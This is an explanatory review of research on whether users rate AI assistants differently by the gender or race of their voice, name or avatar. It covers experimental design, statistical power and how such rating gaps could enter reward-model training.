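# How users rate AI assistants with gendered or racialized personas and voices, and whether the ratings can bias training

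## Why assistants have a gender or race, and why their ratings matter

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in written or spoken conversation. Most present an identity, or persona, through their name, voice, picture, dialect or manner. Listeners hear a voice assistant's voice as a woman's or a man's, and often as belonging to a region or an ethnic group. A chatbot may have a first name, portrait or writing style that leads users to similar inferences. A persona cue is any single feature, such as vocal pitch or a first name, from which users infer gender or race. An assistant has a racialized persona if users assign it to a racial or ethnic group, whether or not its designers meant them to. Users also rate assistants, and companies use some of those ratings in training, so a persona that changes the ratings could also change how the assistant behaves.

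Suppose two customers ask an airline's voice assistant for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. It correctly tells both, in the same words, that the airline cannot refund the fare but will give credit toward a later flight. The customer who hears this in a man's voice presses thumbs up, and the one who hears it in a woman's voice presses thumbs down. Two ratings can't establish that the voice mattered, since the second customer may have needed the money more. But suppose the airline repeats this over 20,000 calls, giving the same answer in one of the two voices chosen at random, and 70% of ratings for one voice are positive and 64% for the other. The voice must then account for nearly all of the six-point difference. A rating gap is a difference like this in average rating between two personas that behave the same way.

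*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes an AI facilitator for a live-event platform that its team had given a male voice. A faculty member asked whether the team could offer a female voice too. Brennan and Cheong noted that if two agents share a personality and differ only in voice, people can choose between them only by the gender they would rather hear in that role. They proposed giving any second agent its own personality, but warned that a team might make the female character warmer and more deferential out of habit. They collected no ratings. Ratings of agents with different personalities would also have been hard to interpret, since users might score the new character differently because of its behavior rather than its voice.

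### Where personas come from

Companies set many personas through defaults, the voice or name a product has before a user changes the settings. *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*, a 2020 paper from the American research institute Brookings, reports that Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant all launched with female-sounding default voices between 2011 and 2016. Together they held an estimated 92.4% of the US market for smartphone assistants. By 2020 the companies relied somewhat less on female defaults. Siri had both a male and a female voice in 34 of its 41 language settings, though it still started with the female one in about 27 of them, including US English. Google had begun to assign the starting voice at random and to label its voices with colors such as red and orange. Random assignment is also useful for research, at least until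 users start switching voices. When the Brookings researchers asked the four assistants whether they were women or men, none claimed a gender, although most listeners would have immediately heard their voices as male or female.

Names and pictures matter more for text chatbots. In the count that researchers cite most often, Feine and colleagues (2020) used software to guess the gender of 1,375 chatbots in the chatbots.org directory from each bot's name, the face in its avatar and the pronouns in its description. *Are Female Chatbots More Empathic?* (Jung and Bozzon, 2023) gives the result as about 77% female. The count predates ChatGPT, and many of the bots were customer-service and sales characters with a human face, so the figure describes the chatbots of that period rather than today's assistants. Counts by race are much scarcer. The undated *Types of Embodiment* draws on the same directory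 and reports that 470 of 531 female human avatars, or about 88%, had Caucasian features.

One explanation for why so many assistants are female, cited by Jung and Bozzon, is that people choose female personas, knowingly or not, to make machines seem more human. Critics have worried more about the effects of this choice than the motive for it. A 2019 UNESCO report, summarized by Brookings, concluded that the prominence of female-sounding assistants encourages a stereotype of women as submissive and compliant.

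Users also create personas. Brennan and Cheong list the tools that developers now give them: style presets, sliders for particular traits, and free-text boxes for writing a character's definition and backstory, as on the companion services Character.AI and Kindroid. There, users can choose a character's gender and ethnicity, and those who choose different personas may also differ in what they want and how generously they rate. A difference in raw average ratings between user-made characters could therefore be due to their users as much as to the personas.

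### What the main assistants offer in 2026

The largest assistants now come with menus of voices, and the companies label those menus in quite different ways.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page, lists nine main voices and describes each by manner, without mentioning gender. Cove is "composed and direct", Maple "cheerful and candid". New users choose a voice in the app before their first spoken conversation. OpenAI also offers extra voices for particular languages, usually in pairs. The one extra English voice is called Bubbie, which is also a Yiddish word for grandmother, so the name alone can suggest a gender, an age and an ethnic background. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*, the company recorded five actors in San Francisco and launched their voices in September 2023. Four of the five, Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper, are still among the main voices.

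Amazon openly labels Alexa's voices by gender. Alexa+, the current version of the assistant, has four masculine and four feminine voices, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* directs users who miss the original Alexa to the option labeled "Feminine 2, relaxed". The voices also include regional dialects, according to GeekWire's *Pick Alexa's personality*, and users can combine any voice with a personality style such as Brief, Chill or Sweet. Because the same curt style can come in a masculine or a feminine voice, Amazon could in principle compare how users respond to curtness from each.

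Google has gone furthest in offering regional accents. In November 2026, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 regional voices for Google's Gemini assistant. They cover US, UK and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean, according to *Google expands Gemini's voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026). More than ten are for the UK, including Geordie, Scouse, Welsh and Multicultural London English, a dialect that developed among young people in ethnically mixed parts of London. Google worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm. It does not label the voices by region, and asking Gemini which accent it is using does not help, so users must identify each accent by ear. The chosen voice also reads written replies aloud in ordinary chats, so different users can hear the same text in dozens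 of accents. In early December, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) reported more than 2,000 voices in Google's newest audio models.

Some companies also let users adjust an assistant's voice, or are preparing to. *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026) reported in July that Google was testing controls for energy, warmth, formality and speed. Apple showed sliders for Siri's voice in June, according to *Siri AI's potential to rival Alexa+ is limited* (Watson, 2026). Apple had earlier added a voice of ambiguous gender for English-language Siri, which Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) interpreted in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* as a move toward wider representation.

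A single female default mainly raised questions about gender. Menus like Google's also raise questions about race, region and class. They spread the ratings over many more personas, so each persona gets fewer ratings and a gap for any one of them is harder to detect.

### Two ideas behind most of the studies

Most research on how an assistant's persona or voice affects its ratings rests on two ideas from psychology and communication studies, both older than today's assistants.

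In 2002, Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, which holds that people judge social groups mainly by warmth, or how well-meaning the group seems, and competence, or how able it seems. The reasoning is that anyone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger intends harm and could carry it out. People tend to see high-status groups as competent, and groups that compete with their own as cold. They often rate a group high on one dimension and low on the other. Fiske's American respondents tended to rate elderly people as warm but less competent, and rich people and Asian people as competent but less warm.

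The model makes testable predictions about assistants. If users apply common gender stereotypes to them, a woman's voice should raise ratings of warmth and lower ratings of competence, even when the words stay the same. Ratings of a racialized persona should likewise reflect how warm and competent users consider that racial group. An overall rating combines the two dimensions, though, so a gain on one could cancel out a loss on the other. The overall rating also depends on the task, since people may care more about competence in a tax adviser and more about warmth in a companion.

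Users can rate personas of the same gender differently on warmth and competence. Jung and Bozzon point out that users may see a grandmother character as warm but not very competent, and a teenage girl as the reverse. They also compare two Microsoft chatbots that people could perceive as female. Xiaoice, which Microsoft marketed as a "sympathetic ear", gained millions of monthly users. Tay, the "AI with zero chill", attracted trolls, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. The comparison is loose because the two bots ran in different countries and did different things, but it is a reason not to treat "female chatbot" as a single experimental condition.

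To extend the stereotype content model from people to software, researchers rely on the claim that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers aren't people. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed this idea at Stanford in the 1990s. In an experiment that Nass published with Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber in 1994, participants took a lesson from a computer and then evaluated its performance. Those who answered the questions on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who answered on a different one, much as people are politer about a teacher to the teacher's face. A 1997 experiment tested whether people also apply gender stereotypes to computer voices.

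Nass attributed such behavior to habit. He argued that when a machine uses language, takes turns and fills a human role, these cues are enough to trigger a social response, which people seldom stop to correct. If he was right, telling users that the assistant has no gender should make little difference.

In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggested that the effect may occur only with technology that is still new to people. An assistant that speaks with a regional accent and can be interrupted mid-sentence has far more human cues than a desktop machine of 1994, so her result does not necessarily apply to it. But researchers now have to show the effect in current assistants rather than assume it from the classic experiments.

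### How a rating becomes part of training

User feedback is any sign from users of how well an assistant did. Some of it is explicit, such as a thumbs up or a star rating. The rest is implicit, such as when a customer hears the refund answer and then complains to the airline, deletes the app or comes back the following week.

Researchers call the assistant's model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing replies. Given the refund request, the airline's assistant might give a bare refusal 40% of the time and mention the flight credit 60% of the time, and training on such signals changes those percentages.

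Training uses scores, but people cannot score every reply that a model produces during training. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgments to predict how people would judge replies they have never seen. For the refund request, the reward model might score the bare refusal 0.3 and the reply that mentions the credit 0.8. Training then shifts the policy toward replies with higher scores. If the human judgments contain a systematic error, the reward model can learn it and apply it to every reply it scores.

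Those judgments come in two main forms. Pointwise feedback is a rating of one reply on its own. When the customer presses thumbs down after the refund answer, the airline cannot tell which answer the customer would have liked better. Pairwise feedback is a choice between two replies to the same prompt. If a customer sees the bare refusal next to the reply with the credit and picks the second, the airline learns which reply this customer prefers, but not whether the customer thought either was good.

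Users give deployed assistants many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI, for one, has used such ratings in training. OpenAI may train on transcripts of voice conversations if a user's settings allow it, but it uses the audio only if the user chooses to share it. If a rating were used in training with only the transcript, a reward model could link the score only to the words of the reply, even if the voice had caused it.

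The evidence therefore has to answer two questions. The first is whether users give different average ratings to assistants that behave alike and differ only in the gender or race they present. Experiments with users can settle this. The second is whether any such difference persists through feedback collection and reward model training and changes what the policy does. That also depends on which feedback companies collect, which they discard, and how the training calculations handle the rest.

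## How users assign a gender or race to an assistant, and how studies measure it

Users can rate an assistant lower for seeming female or Black only if something about it gave them that impression. Some persona cues give that impression more strongly than others.

### What users infer from each cue

Listeners rely most on pitch to judge a speaker's gender. Pitch reflects how many times a second the vocal folds vibrate, on average about 100 to 120 hertz for men and 200 to 220 for women, according to Mooshammer and Etzrodt. A voice between about 145 and 165 hertz can sound like either. Listeners also use timbre, which depends largely on formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. Men's formants are lower because their vocal tracts are longer, about 18 cm compared with 15 cm for women. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* reports that pitch and formants together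 account for 98.8% of the difference people hear between male and female voices. *Voice gender diversity*, a 2025 review, found mixed results on how much formants add to pitch.

Developers who want a neutral voice can't just change the pitch. In a test with 35 listeners, *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) shifted one man's voice up by four semitones, but it still did not stand out from other male voices. That shift raises the frequency by about 26%, which would take a voice at 110 hertz only to about 139 hertz.

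Even a voice in the ambiguous range may not sound neutral. When Mooshammer and Etzrodt played one to German-speaking participants, only 20% chose the midpoint of a five-point scale, while 46% leaned toward male and 34% toward female. The average was near the middle because the two leanings almost canceled out, so reporting only the average would have made the voice seem neutral.

Accent suggests a region and often an ethnic group. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), listeners readily assign race and regional identity to synthetic voices, but they don't always agree. Listeners split almost evenly over whether two newer Siri voices sounded Black or White. A standard accent is also a cue, even if some users no longer notice it. Many participants in *It's not a representation of me* (2025) felt that American and British accents dominate AI voices.

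Written text can suggest race through dialect. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) collected comments on chatbots that wrote in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, or in queer slang. One participant said the African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another thought the chatbot using queer slang was mocking queer people. These participants recognized which group the language came from but did not accept the chatbot as a member. A low rating could therefore reflect prejudice against the group or annoyance at the imitation. Dialect in text and an ethnic accent in speech are separate cues. *Finding A Voice* (2025) tested both with speakers of African American English and got different results for each.

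Researchers can easily vary an assistant's name to suggest a gender. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) lists pairs from earlier experiments, such as James and Mary, or Nero and Nera. Finding a neutral name is harder. Ashley Martin, a researcher at Stanford, tried the invented name Miuu, but participants still assumed a "he" or a "she", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

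An assistant's face can outweigh other cues to its gender. In *Beyond or within the binary?*, Lai and Tang (2026) interviewed 12 young people in China who used chatbots every day. For many of them, the cartoon woman who represents ByteDance's chatbot Doubao determined the gender they assigned it. However, Seaborn and colleagues note that people may see the same humanoid robot, Pepper, as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West.

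When an assistant has no face or voice, users infer its gender from its manner and the topic of conversation. One of Lai and Tang's interviewees compared the chatbot DeepSeek to a "science/engineering guy" because it produced structured outlines, and its rival Kimi to a "liberal arts girl" because it polished prose. Others perceived a lecturing tone as male and a comforting one as female. The study interviewed twelve people, some recruited through acquaintances, so it can't establish how common such impressions are.

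In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) tested how a chatbot's manner and the topic of conversation affect the gender people assign to it. Each of 1,060 US adults had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. A hidden prompt told the model how masculine or feminine to seem, from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and participants rated it on the same scale. Their average ratings followed the prompts but stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Models given feminine prompts wrote longer replies with words like "aww" and "sweetie", while those given masculine prompts wrote short, direct ones. At the masculine end of the scale, participants rated models as most masculine when the topic was sports and least masculine when it was relationships. One participant rated a chatbot prompted to be "very feminine" as slightly masculine because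 it knew about mixed martial arts. Participants knew from the start that they would be judging gender, so the experiment shows what they can infer when asked, but not how often users think about a chatbot's gender.

An assistant's manner is a difficult cue to use in research on ratings because users also judge the manner itself. Users who like a warm assistant that they think of as female may be responding only to its warmth.

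### The perceived gender of ChatGPT

ChatGPT launched without a face, voice or human name, so it was a good test of which gender people assume by default. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 people. In the first, participants watched a short video of ChatGPT providing information, writing text, helping with code or summarizing an article. About 250 of them then had to choose between male and female, and 75% of those chose male.

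In two other studies, Wong and Kim asked 550 people to give ChatGPT a human first name. Among the names that participants themselves classed as male or female, 81% were male in one study and 85% in the other. The most popular name was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "chat", but a large male majority remained after Wong and Kim dropped every name beginning with "Ch".

The researchers suspected that people were applying the stereotypes that men are competent and women are warm. In the last study, they randomly assigned 300 people to watch ChatGPT either summarize text or give emotional support. On average, the first group's ratings leaned male and the second group's leaned female, with only 31% of the second group rating ChatGPT on the male side. The paper describes 8 on the rating scale as "definitely male" but counts high scores as female. The description is probably wrong, because the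 scale agrees with the forced choices in the first study only if low scores mean male.

People may not believe ChatGPT has a gender. When Wong and Kim offered "neutral" as a third answer, 93% chose it, 7% chose male and nobody chose female. Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender* (2025) reports a December 2025 survey that asked 1,000 US adults a similar question. In that survey, 82% said ChatGPT had no gender, 7% said it was female and 5% said it was male. The difference between the female and male figures could easily be due to chance.

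Forced choices and invented names can reveal an association that people would not endorse as a belief. The association seems to persist in some form. Fadaei and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a male default for gender-neutral chatbots, and in their own experiment the models prompted to be "neither masculine nor feminine" averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of 3. A lean this small gives users much less to react to than a voice that nearly everyone hears as a woman's, so it gives little reason to expect a large rating gap.

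### How an experiment isolates a persona

To measure a rating gap, researchers have to vary only the persona. They give every persona the same script because wording can change how a voice comes across. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) paired voices designed to sound seductive with either flirtatious text or a standard reading passage. With the standard passage, the share of sexualized adjectives that listeners chose fell from 57% to 36% for the female voices and from 46% to 18% for the male ones. A language model may write differently once its prompt gives it a woman's name, so researchers can generate the replies once and attach the same text to each persona.

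When a study randomly assigns personas to enough users, each persona gets about the same mix of generous and harsh raters, so differences between users should not bias the comparison.

Researchers also need to check that participants perceive the intended identity. Mahmood and Huang (2023) did this in a pilot study for *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*. Listeners rated each voice from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine) across tasks that people stereotype as male, female or neither. The feminine voice averaged 1.14 and the masculine one 4.52. One of the two candidates for an ambiguous voice averaged 2.65, detectably on the feminine side, so they used the other.

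Many researchers who manipulate an agent's gender do not check how participants perceive it. Seaborn and colleagues reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 on robots, virtual characters, chatbots and voice assistants. They report that a third of studies manipulated gender without this check. The exact count is 54 of the 191 papers they assessed, or 28%, but dozens of the 191 were not about agent gender. Only 43 of the studies they kept both manipulated gender and checked how people perceived it, so among studies that manipulated gender, more may have skipped the check than done it.

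Results are hard to interpret unless a study checks that participants perceived the intended gender or race. If a study finds no rating gap, participants may have barely noticed the voice's gender. If it does find one, they may have been responding to a voice that sounded younger or more robotic. The same problem applies to race, since listeners may not hear a voice as Black even if a designer chose it to sound that way.

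### The problem with one voice per condition

A voice that passes the check can still give misleading results, because voices differ in more than gender. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, tested whether people can hear extroversion in a synthetic voice. They picked the most and least extroverted man and woman from 11 volunteers and used software to make a synthetic voice from each person's recording. 388 students at Georgia Tech each heard two voices of the same gender read the same text and rated how extroverted each sounded. The students could tell the introverted and extroverted female voices apart, but not the male ones.

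Hackney and colleagues used only one voice per condition, so their results can't establish whether women's voices convey personality better than men's. The introverted male voice had a noticeable Southern US accent that the design had not called for, and listeners may have been reacting to that. Hackney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the accent from that of gender or personality. Adding listeners would have made the measured differences between those four voices more precise, but would still have revealed little about men's and women's voices in general.

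Suppose voices of the same gender differ in average rating because of accent, apparent age and clarity, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.3 stars. If a researcher picks one man's voice and one woman's at random, the difference between their average ratings will have a standard deviation of about 0.42 stars even if gender has no effect. With ten voices of each gender, the standard deviation of the difference between the two groups' averages falls to about 0.13 stars.

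Another approach is to change only the gender cues in a single voice. Mooshammer and Etzrodt altered the pitch and formants of one synthetic voice to produce male, female and ambiguous versions with the same accent and speech patterns. This removes most of the accidental differences between versions, but the result could still be peculiar to that voice, so ideally a study would use several starting voices. Heavy editing can also make a voice sound unnatural.

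### How many participants a study needs

The number of participants limits how small a rating gap a study can find. Researchers usually express the gap in standard deviations. If individual ratings on a five-star scale have a standard deviation of one star, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations is a fifth of a star. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. Most researchers aim for 80%, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

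n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the gap in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. A gap of 0.2 needs about 390 people per group. Two groups of 20 can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.9, which is very large for a difference in voice alone. A similar calculation for the airline's six-point gap in thumbs-up ratings gives about 960 ratings per voice.

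Studies in which each person rates both personas can use fewer people, because researchers can compare each person's two ratings. But participants who hear the same words in a man's voice and then a woman's may guess the study's purpose and give the two voices more similar ratings.

When a small study finds no difference between groups, that is only weak evidence that no difference exists. If the true gap is 0.2 standard deviations and each group has 20 people, the study will detect it only about one time in ten. In Hackney and colleagues' study, for example, male students who were more extroverted tended to hear the first voice as more extroverted too, a weak correlation of 0.15, while female students showed no significant correlation. But the study included 276 men and only 102 women. Even if the correlation were just as strong among women, a sample of 102 would detect it only about a third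 of the time.

Positive results from small studies are also weak evidence. With 20 people per group, an observed rating gap must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.2, any study that detects it will overstate it at least threefold. Suppose researchers run 100 such studies where the true gap is 0.2 and another 100 where there is no gap. About ten of the first set and five of the second will be significant, so a third of the positive findings will be false. If journals publish mainly the positive findings, readers will see large rating gaps and have no way to tell which are real.

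## Do users rate female and male assistants differently when they behave the same?

Much of the research on gendered assistants goes back to an experiment with 40 participants, in which Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether a voice alone would lead people to apply gender stereotypes to a computer. They removed every other sign of gender and did not mislead anyone about where the voices came from. A tutor computer with a man's or a woman's voice taught participants facts about computers and technology, and about love and relationships. Participants took a test on the facts, and then an evaluator computer, also with a man's or a woman's voice, commented on the tutor's performance, mostly with praise. Finally, participants rated both computers.

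The experiment tested whether people apply three gender stereotypes to computers, and participants applied all three. They found the female tutor more informative about relationships and the male tutor more informative about computers. They thought better of a tutor if a male voice had praised it than if a female voice had. They also found the female evaluator less friendly than the male one, although both made identical comments.

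These results don't show that participants consistently rated one gender higher. The tutor's advantage depended on the topic, and the female evaluator was rated less friendly, even though the usual stereotype would favor a woman on that trait. The sample was small, so the published effects may well be overstated.

### A replication that found no gender effect

*Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) repeated the tutoring part of the experiment with modern synthetic voices. The 85 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Davis, and 61 of them were women. Each took two online lessons from a "TutorBot", one on each of the original topics, with a female voice for one lesson and a male voice for the other. The text of each fact also appeared on screen. One group heard American accents and the other heard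 Castilian Spanish accents. After each lesson, participants tried to recognize which of ten statements they had heard, then rated the tutor from 0 to 100 on competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability.

The voice's gender had no significant effect on any of the four ratings or on recall, either overall or for any single topic. Participants rated the female voice as slightly more helpful about relationships, but chance could easily explain the difference.

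Participants rated the American-accented tutors as more competent, knowledgeable and helpful than the Spanish-accented ones. The paper's conclusion also lists likability, but its analysis found no effect of accent on likability. Participants recognized the facts about equally well in both accents, so trouble following the lesson probably doesn't explain the lower ratings.

Part of the answer may be that gender norms have changed since 1997, as Jones and Zellou suggest, but they also cite a 2020 experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which people still found a female-voiced assistant more likable and less competent than a male-voiced one. The students may also have been less impressed by a talking machine than people were in 1997, which would fit Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar. They could have paid less attention to the voice because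 the facts were written on the screen. The replication could not test the stereotypes about praise and judgment because the TutorBot had no evaluator.

The design also made the topic stereotype hard to detect. Students who heard the woman on relationships heard the man on technology, so both lessons fitted the stereotype for them and neither did for the other students. Testing the stereotype therefore meant comparing two groups of about 42 people, which can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The study is better evidence against a general preference for male or female voices, because every student rated one of each. Accents were also compared between groups, and if those groups were about equal in size, the accent gap must have been substantial, at least 0.4 standard deviations, to reach significance.

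### Do users find female assistants warmer?

Jung and Bozzon give the usual summary of this research, that people see female agents as warmer and male agents as more competent. The evidence is stronger for the claim about warmth.

*Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence* (2025) found, in one study with avatars and another with chatbots, that female agents had more social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something. The paper divides warmth into sociability (how friendly an agent seems) and morality (how honest and well-principled it seems). It attributes the difference in social presence to participants finding female agents more sociable, and morality accounted for none of it. This pattern held for both male and female consumers and for products as different as finance and fashion. The researchers assigned each agent's gender but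 could not control how sociable participants found it, so the link between sociability and social presence is only a correlation.

A user can find an assistant friendly without believing what it tells them, so a female persona that is rated warmer may not be rated much higher for accuracy or trust.

Users also rated female agents more favorably in less commercial settings. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender* tested automated follow-up calls after childbirth in China. The participants, women aged 18 to 45 who had given birth, rated the female voice significantly warmer. *Exploring the Impacts of Human-Robot Gender Match on Users' Perceptions of Robots* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 1,100 survey responses about 23 robots and found a general preference for female-looking ones. Women rating female robots gave the highest likability scores. Using 23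 robots makes it less likely that one unusual design determined the result, but the male and female robots may have differed in more than gender.

The best evidence against a warmth gap comes from two experiments on chatbots that give well-being advice, reported in *Beyond Gender Stereotypes* by Helme-Guizon, Broyer and colleagues. In one, 297 people saw a screenshot of a chatbot's welcome message with a male or female name and avatar. In the other, 474 people chatted freely with a working male or female chatbot that recommended exercises. The male and female versions were identical apart from gender, and checks confirmed that participants recognized the intended gender. Neither experiment found a significant difference in warmth, competence, attitude toward the chatbot or intention to use it. *Warm Her, competent Him* (Helme-Guizon, Broyer and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same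 474 conversations, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

These results don't prove that the gap was zero. With two groups of about 237 people, the gap observed in the live experiment must have been smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations, and the true gap could plausibly have been as large as 0.36. Answers to that experiment's warmth questions were also less consistent with each other than answers on the other measures, which makes a small difference harder to detect. Still, a name and a picture did not make people rate the female chatbot as much warmer than the male one. Helme-Guizon and colleagues suggest that voice and language style might have a stronger effect.

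*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of research on humanoid robots, lists a 2020 experiment in which a robot's gender had no overall effect on likability, competence or trust. In a 2019 experiment from the same review, participants rated male agents as more emotionally intelligent than female ones, whether the agents were robots or humans. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the stereotype that women are warmer, since emotional intelligence is close to warmth, though not the same.

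On balance, users tend to find female agents somewhat warmer or more likable. This tendency is far from universal, and it may be too small to notice when chatbots differ only in name and face.

### Do users find male assistants more competent?

The evidence that male assistants seem more competent is weaker, and studies of similar tasks contradict each other.

Finance is a good test because people stereotype it as a male field. Roozen, Raedts and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered AI in banking services*, showed 420 people aged 18 to 75 either a male or a female financial chatbot. Participants judged the male one more competent and were more willing to consult it. But Pfeuffer, Benlian and colleagues (2019) found that people judged conversational agents in mathematics and finance significantly more competent when the agents had female cues, a result the researchers called counterintuitive.

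The date alone is an unlikely explanation, because the stereotype would have had to grow much stronger in six years. The particular agents may have mattered more. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), researchers designed more and less competent-looking faces for female, male and gender-neutral AI managers. In all three groups, participants rated the faces designed to look more competent as more competent. An experiment with one female and one male avatar could therefore find a competence gap just because one face looks more capable.

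Other studies don't support a general male advantage either. The women in the childbirth follow-up study rated the female voice as both warmer and more competent. The researchers thought this might be because their participants were women with experience of childbirth, and a female voice also suits the subject. Jung and Bozzon describe a 2021 study by Borau and colleagues in which people trusted female chatbots more and found them more human, but did not find male chatbots more competent. Neither Jones and Zellou nor Helme-Guizon and colleagues found a competence gap in either direction.

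The task can matter more than the persona. *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 89 people judged male or female robots doing analytical or social tasks. People considered the robots more competent, and trusted their abilities more, when the work was analytical. The robot's gender made no difference. In Jones and Zellou's experiment, the topic also affected competence ratings while the voice's gender did not, but participants rated the tutor as more competent on relationships than on technology.

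A company that gives different jobs to different personas could misread its ratings. Suppose it uses a male persona for tax questions and a female one for emotional support, and users rate tax advice higher on competence whichever persona gives it. The male persona would then have the higher average competence score, and anyone comparing the two averages might wrongly attribute the gap to users' bias against women.

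So users do not consistently rate male assistants as more competent. The narrower claim that people expect more of an assistant whose gender fits the subject is more plausible. The findings of Nass and colleagues, Roozen and colleagues and the childbirth study are consistent with it, but Pfeuffer and colleagues' finance result contradicts it, and Jones and Zellou found no sign of it.

### Trust in advice

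Trust depends on both competence and warmth, because a user must believe that an assistant knows the answer and is giving it honestly. The most detailed experiment on trust in male and female voices was about medical triage, which means deciding whether someone needs immediate care, an appointment or only self-care.

Goodman's 2024 dissertation, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, studied 77 people aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over. Each heard equivalent triage advice from four synthetic voices: a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman. Goodman made the older voices from the younger ones by lowering the pitch 12%, slowing the speech 15% and adding some roughness. More than 90% of participants identified each voice's gender as intended. The age change was less convincing, as participants thought on average that the "older"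 man was 43 and the "older" woman 39.

Participants trusted the younger male voice most, giving it an average of 3.29 on a five-point scale, against 3.19 for the younger female voice, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. Goodman had predicted that they would trust the female voices more. Participants were also slightly more willing to follow advice from the younger male voice, by 5.92 to 5.73 on a seven-point scale. The choice of voice explained only 2% of the variation in trust.

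In the triage study, one particular voice had a small advantage, but there was almost no average difference between the genders. Among the older voices, participants trusted the woman slightly more than the man, at 3.24 against 3.18. Averaged across the younger and older voices, trust was 3.235 for the men and 3.215 for the women, a gap of 0.02 points. Average willingness to follow the advice differed by about 0.03 points out of seven.

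That voice may simply have been the best of the four. Among participants who left comments, seven called the younger male voice human-like, and only one said the same of the younger female voice. Thirteen called the younger female voice artificial, compared with seven for the younger male voice. Each gender's two voices came from a single stock voice, so Goodman's statistics cannot separate an effect of gender from an effect of sound quality. More natural speech alone might explain the extra tenth of a point.

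Goodman also tested whether people trust a voice like their own. People who felt more similar to a voice trusted it more, and this feeling accounted for 13% to 21% of the variation in trust, depending on the voice. Sharing the voice's gender and relative age did not predict trust. The result doesn't show that similarity creates trust, because people who already trust a voice may decide that it is like them.

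Goodman concluded that older participants trusted all four voices equally, while some younger ones had preferences. But the difference between the younger male voice and the younger female voice was similar in every group of listeners: 0.13 points among younger men, 0.09 among both younger women and older men, and 0.08 among older women. None of these differences was significant within its group, so there is little reason to think that one group caused the overall gap.

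By contrast, National Geographic describes an earlier study, co-authored by Goodman's adviser Chris Mayhorn, in which people trusted a female voice more for medication advice and considered female voices more benevolent. Medication advice and triage are closely related, so the difference suggests that the result depends heavily on the particular voices or how the task is set up.

The largest trust gap with a clear size comes from a study of robots. In *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction*, participants worked on a cognitive task with a male or female robot assistant. They rated their trust in the female robot at 6.77 out of 9 on average, and in the male robot at 5.97. The gap is about half a standard deviation. That is more than three times the gap between Goodman's two younger voices, and in the opposite direction. Participants were also more willing to take on a challenging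 task with the female robot. The robot's appearance may have contributed to these differences, which it could not do for an assistant that users only hear.

A few studies have found that ratings depend on the listener's gender. Jung and Bozzon mention a study of charity donations in which men trusted an agent with a female voice more than one with a male voice, while women showed no significant preference. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* lists a 2012 experiment in which people liked robots of their own gender more. Liu and colleagues' much larger survey found neither a same-gender nor an opposite-gender preference across its 23 robots, and Goodman's data don't consistently support either. If such effects exist, a voice's average rating in an app could depend partly on the mix of men and women who use the app.

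### Helpfulness and overall ratings

Helpfulness is probably closest to what a thumbs-up button measures, but researchers ask about it less often than about warmth or competence. Jones and Zellou asked about it directly and found no significant effect of the voice's gender, but a clear effect of accent. Roozen and colleagues found that people were more willing to consult a financial chatbot when it was presented as male. Helme-Guizon and colleagues found no difference between female and male versions of a well-being chatbot in people's attitudes or intention to use it. Willingness to use an assistant again matters to any company that learns from whether users stay or leave, though it is different from finding one answer helpful.

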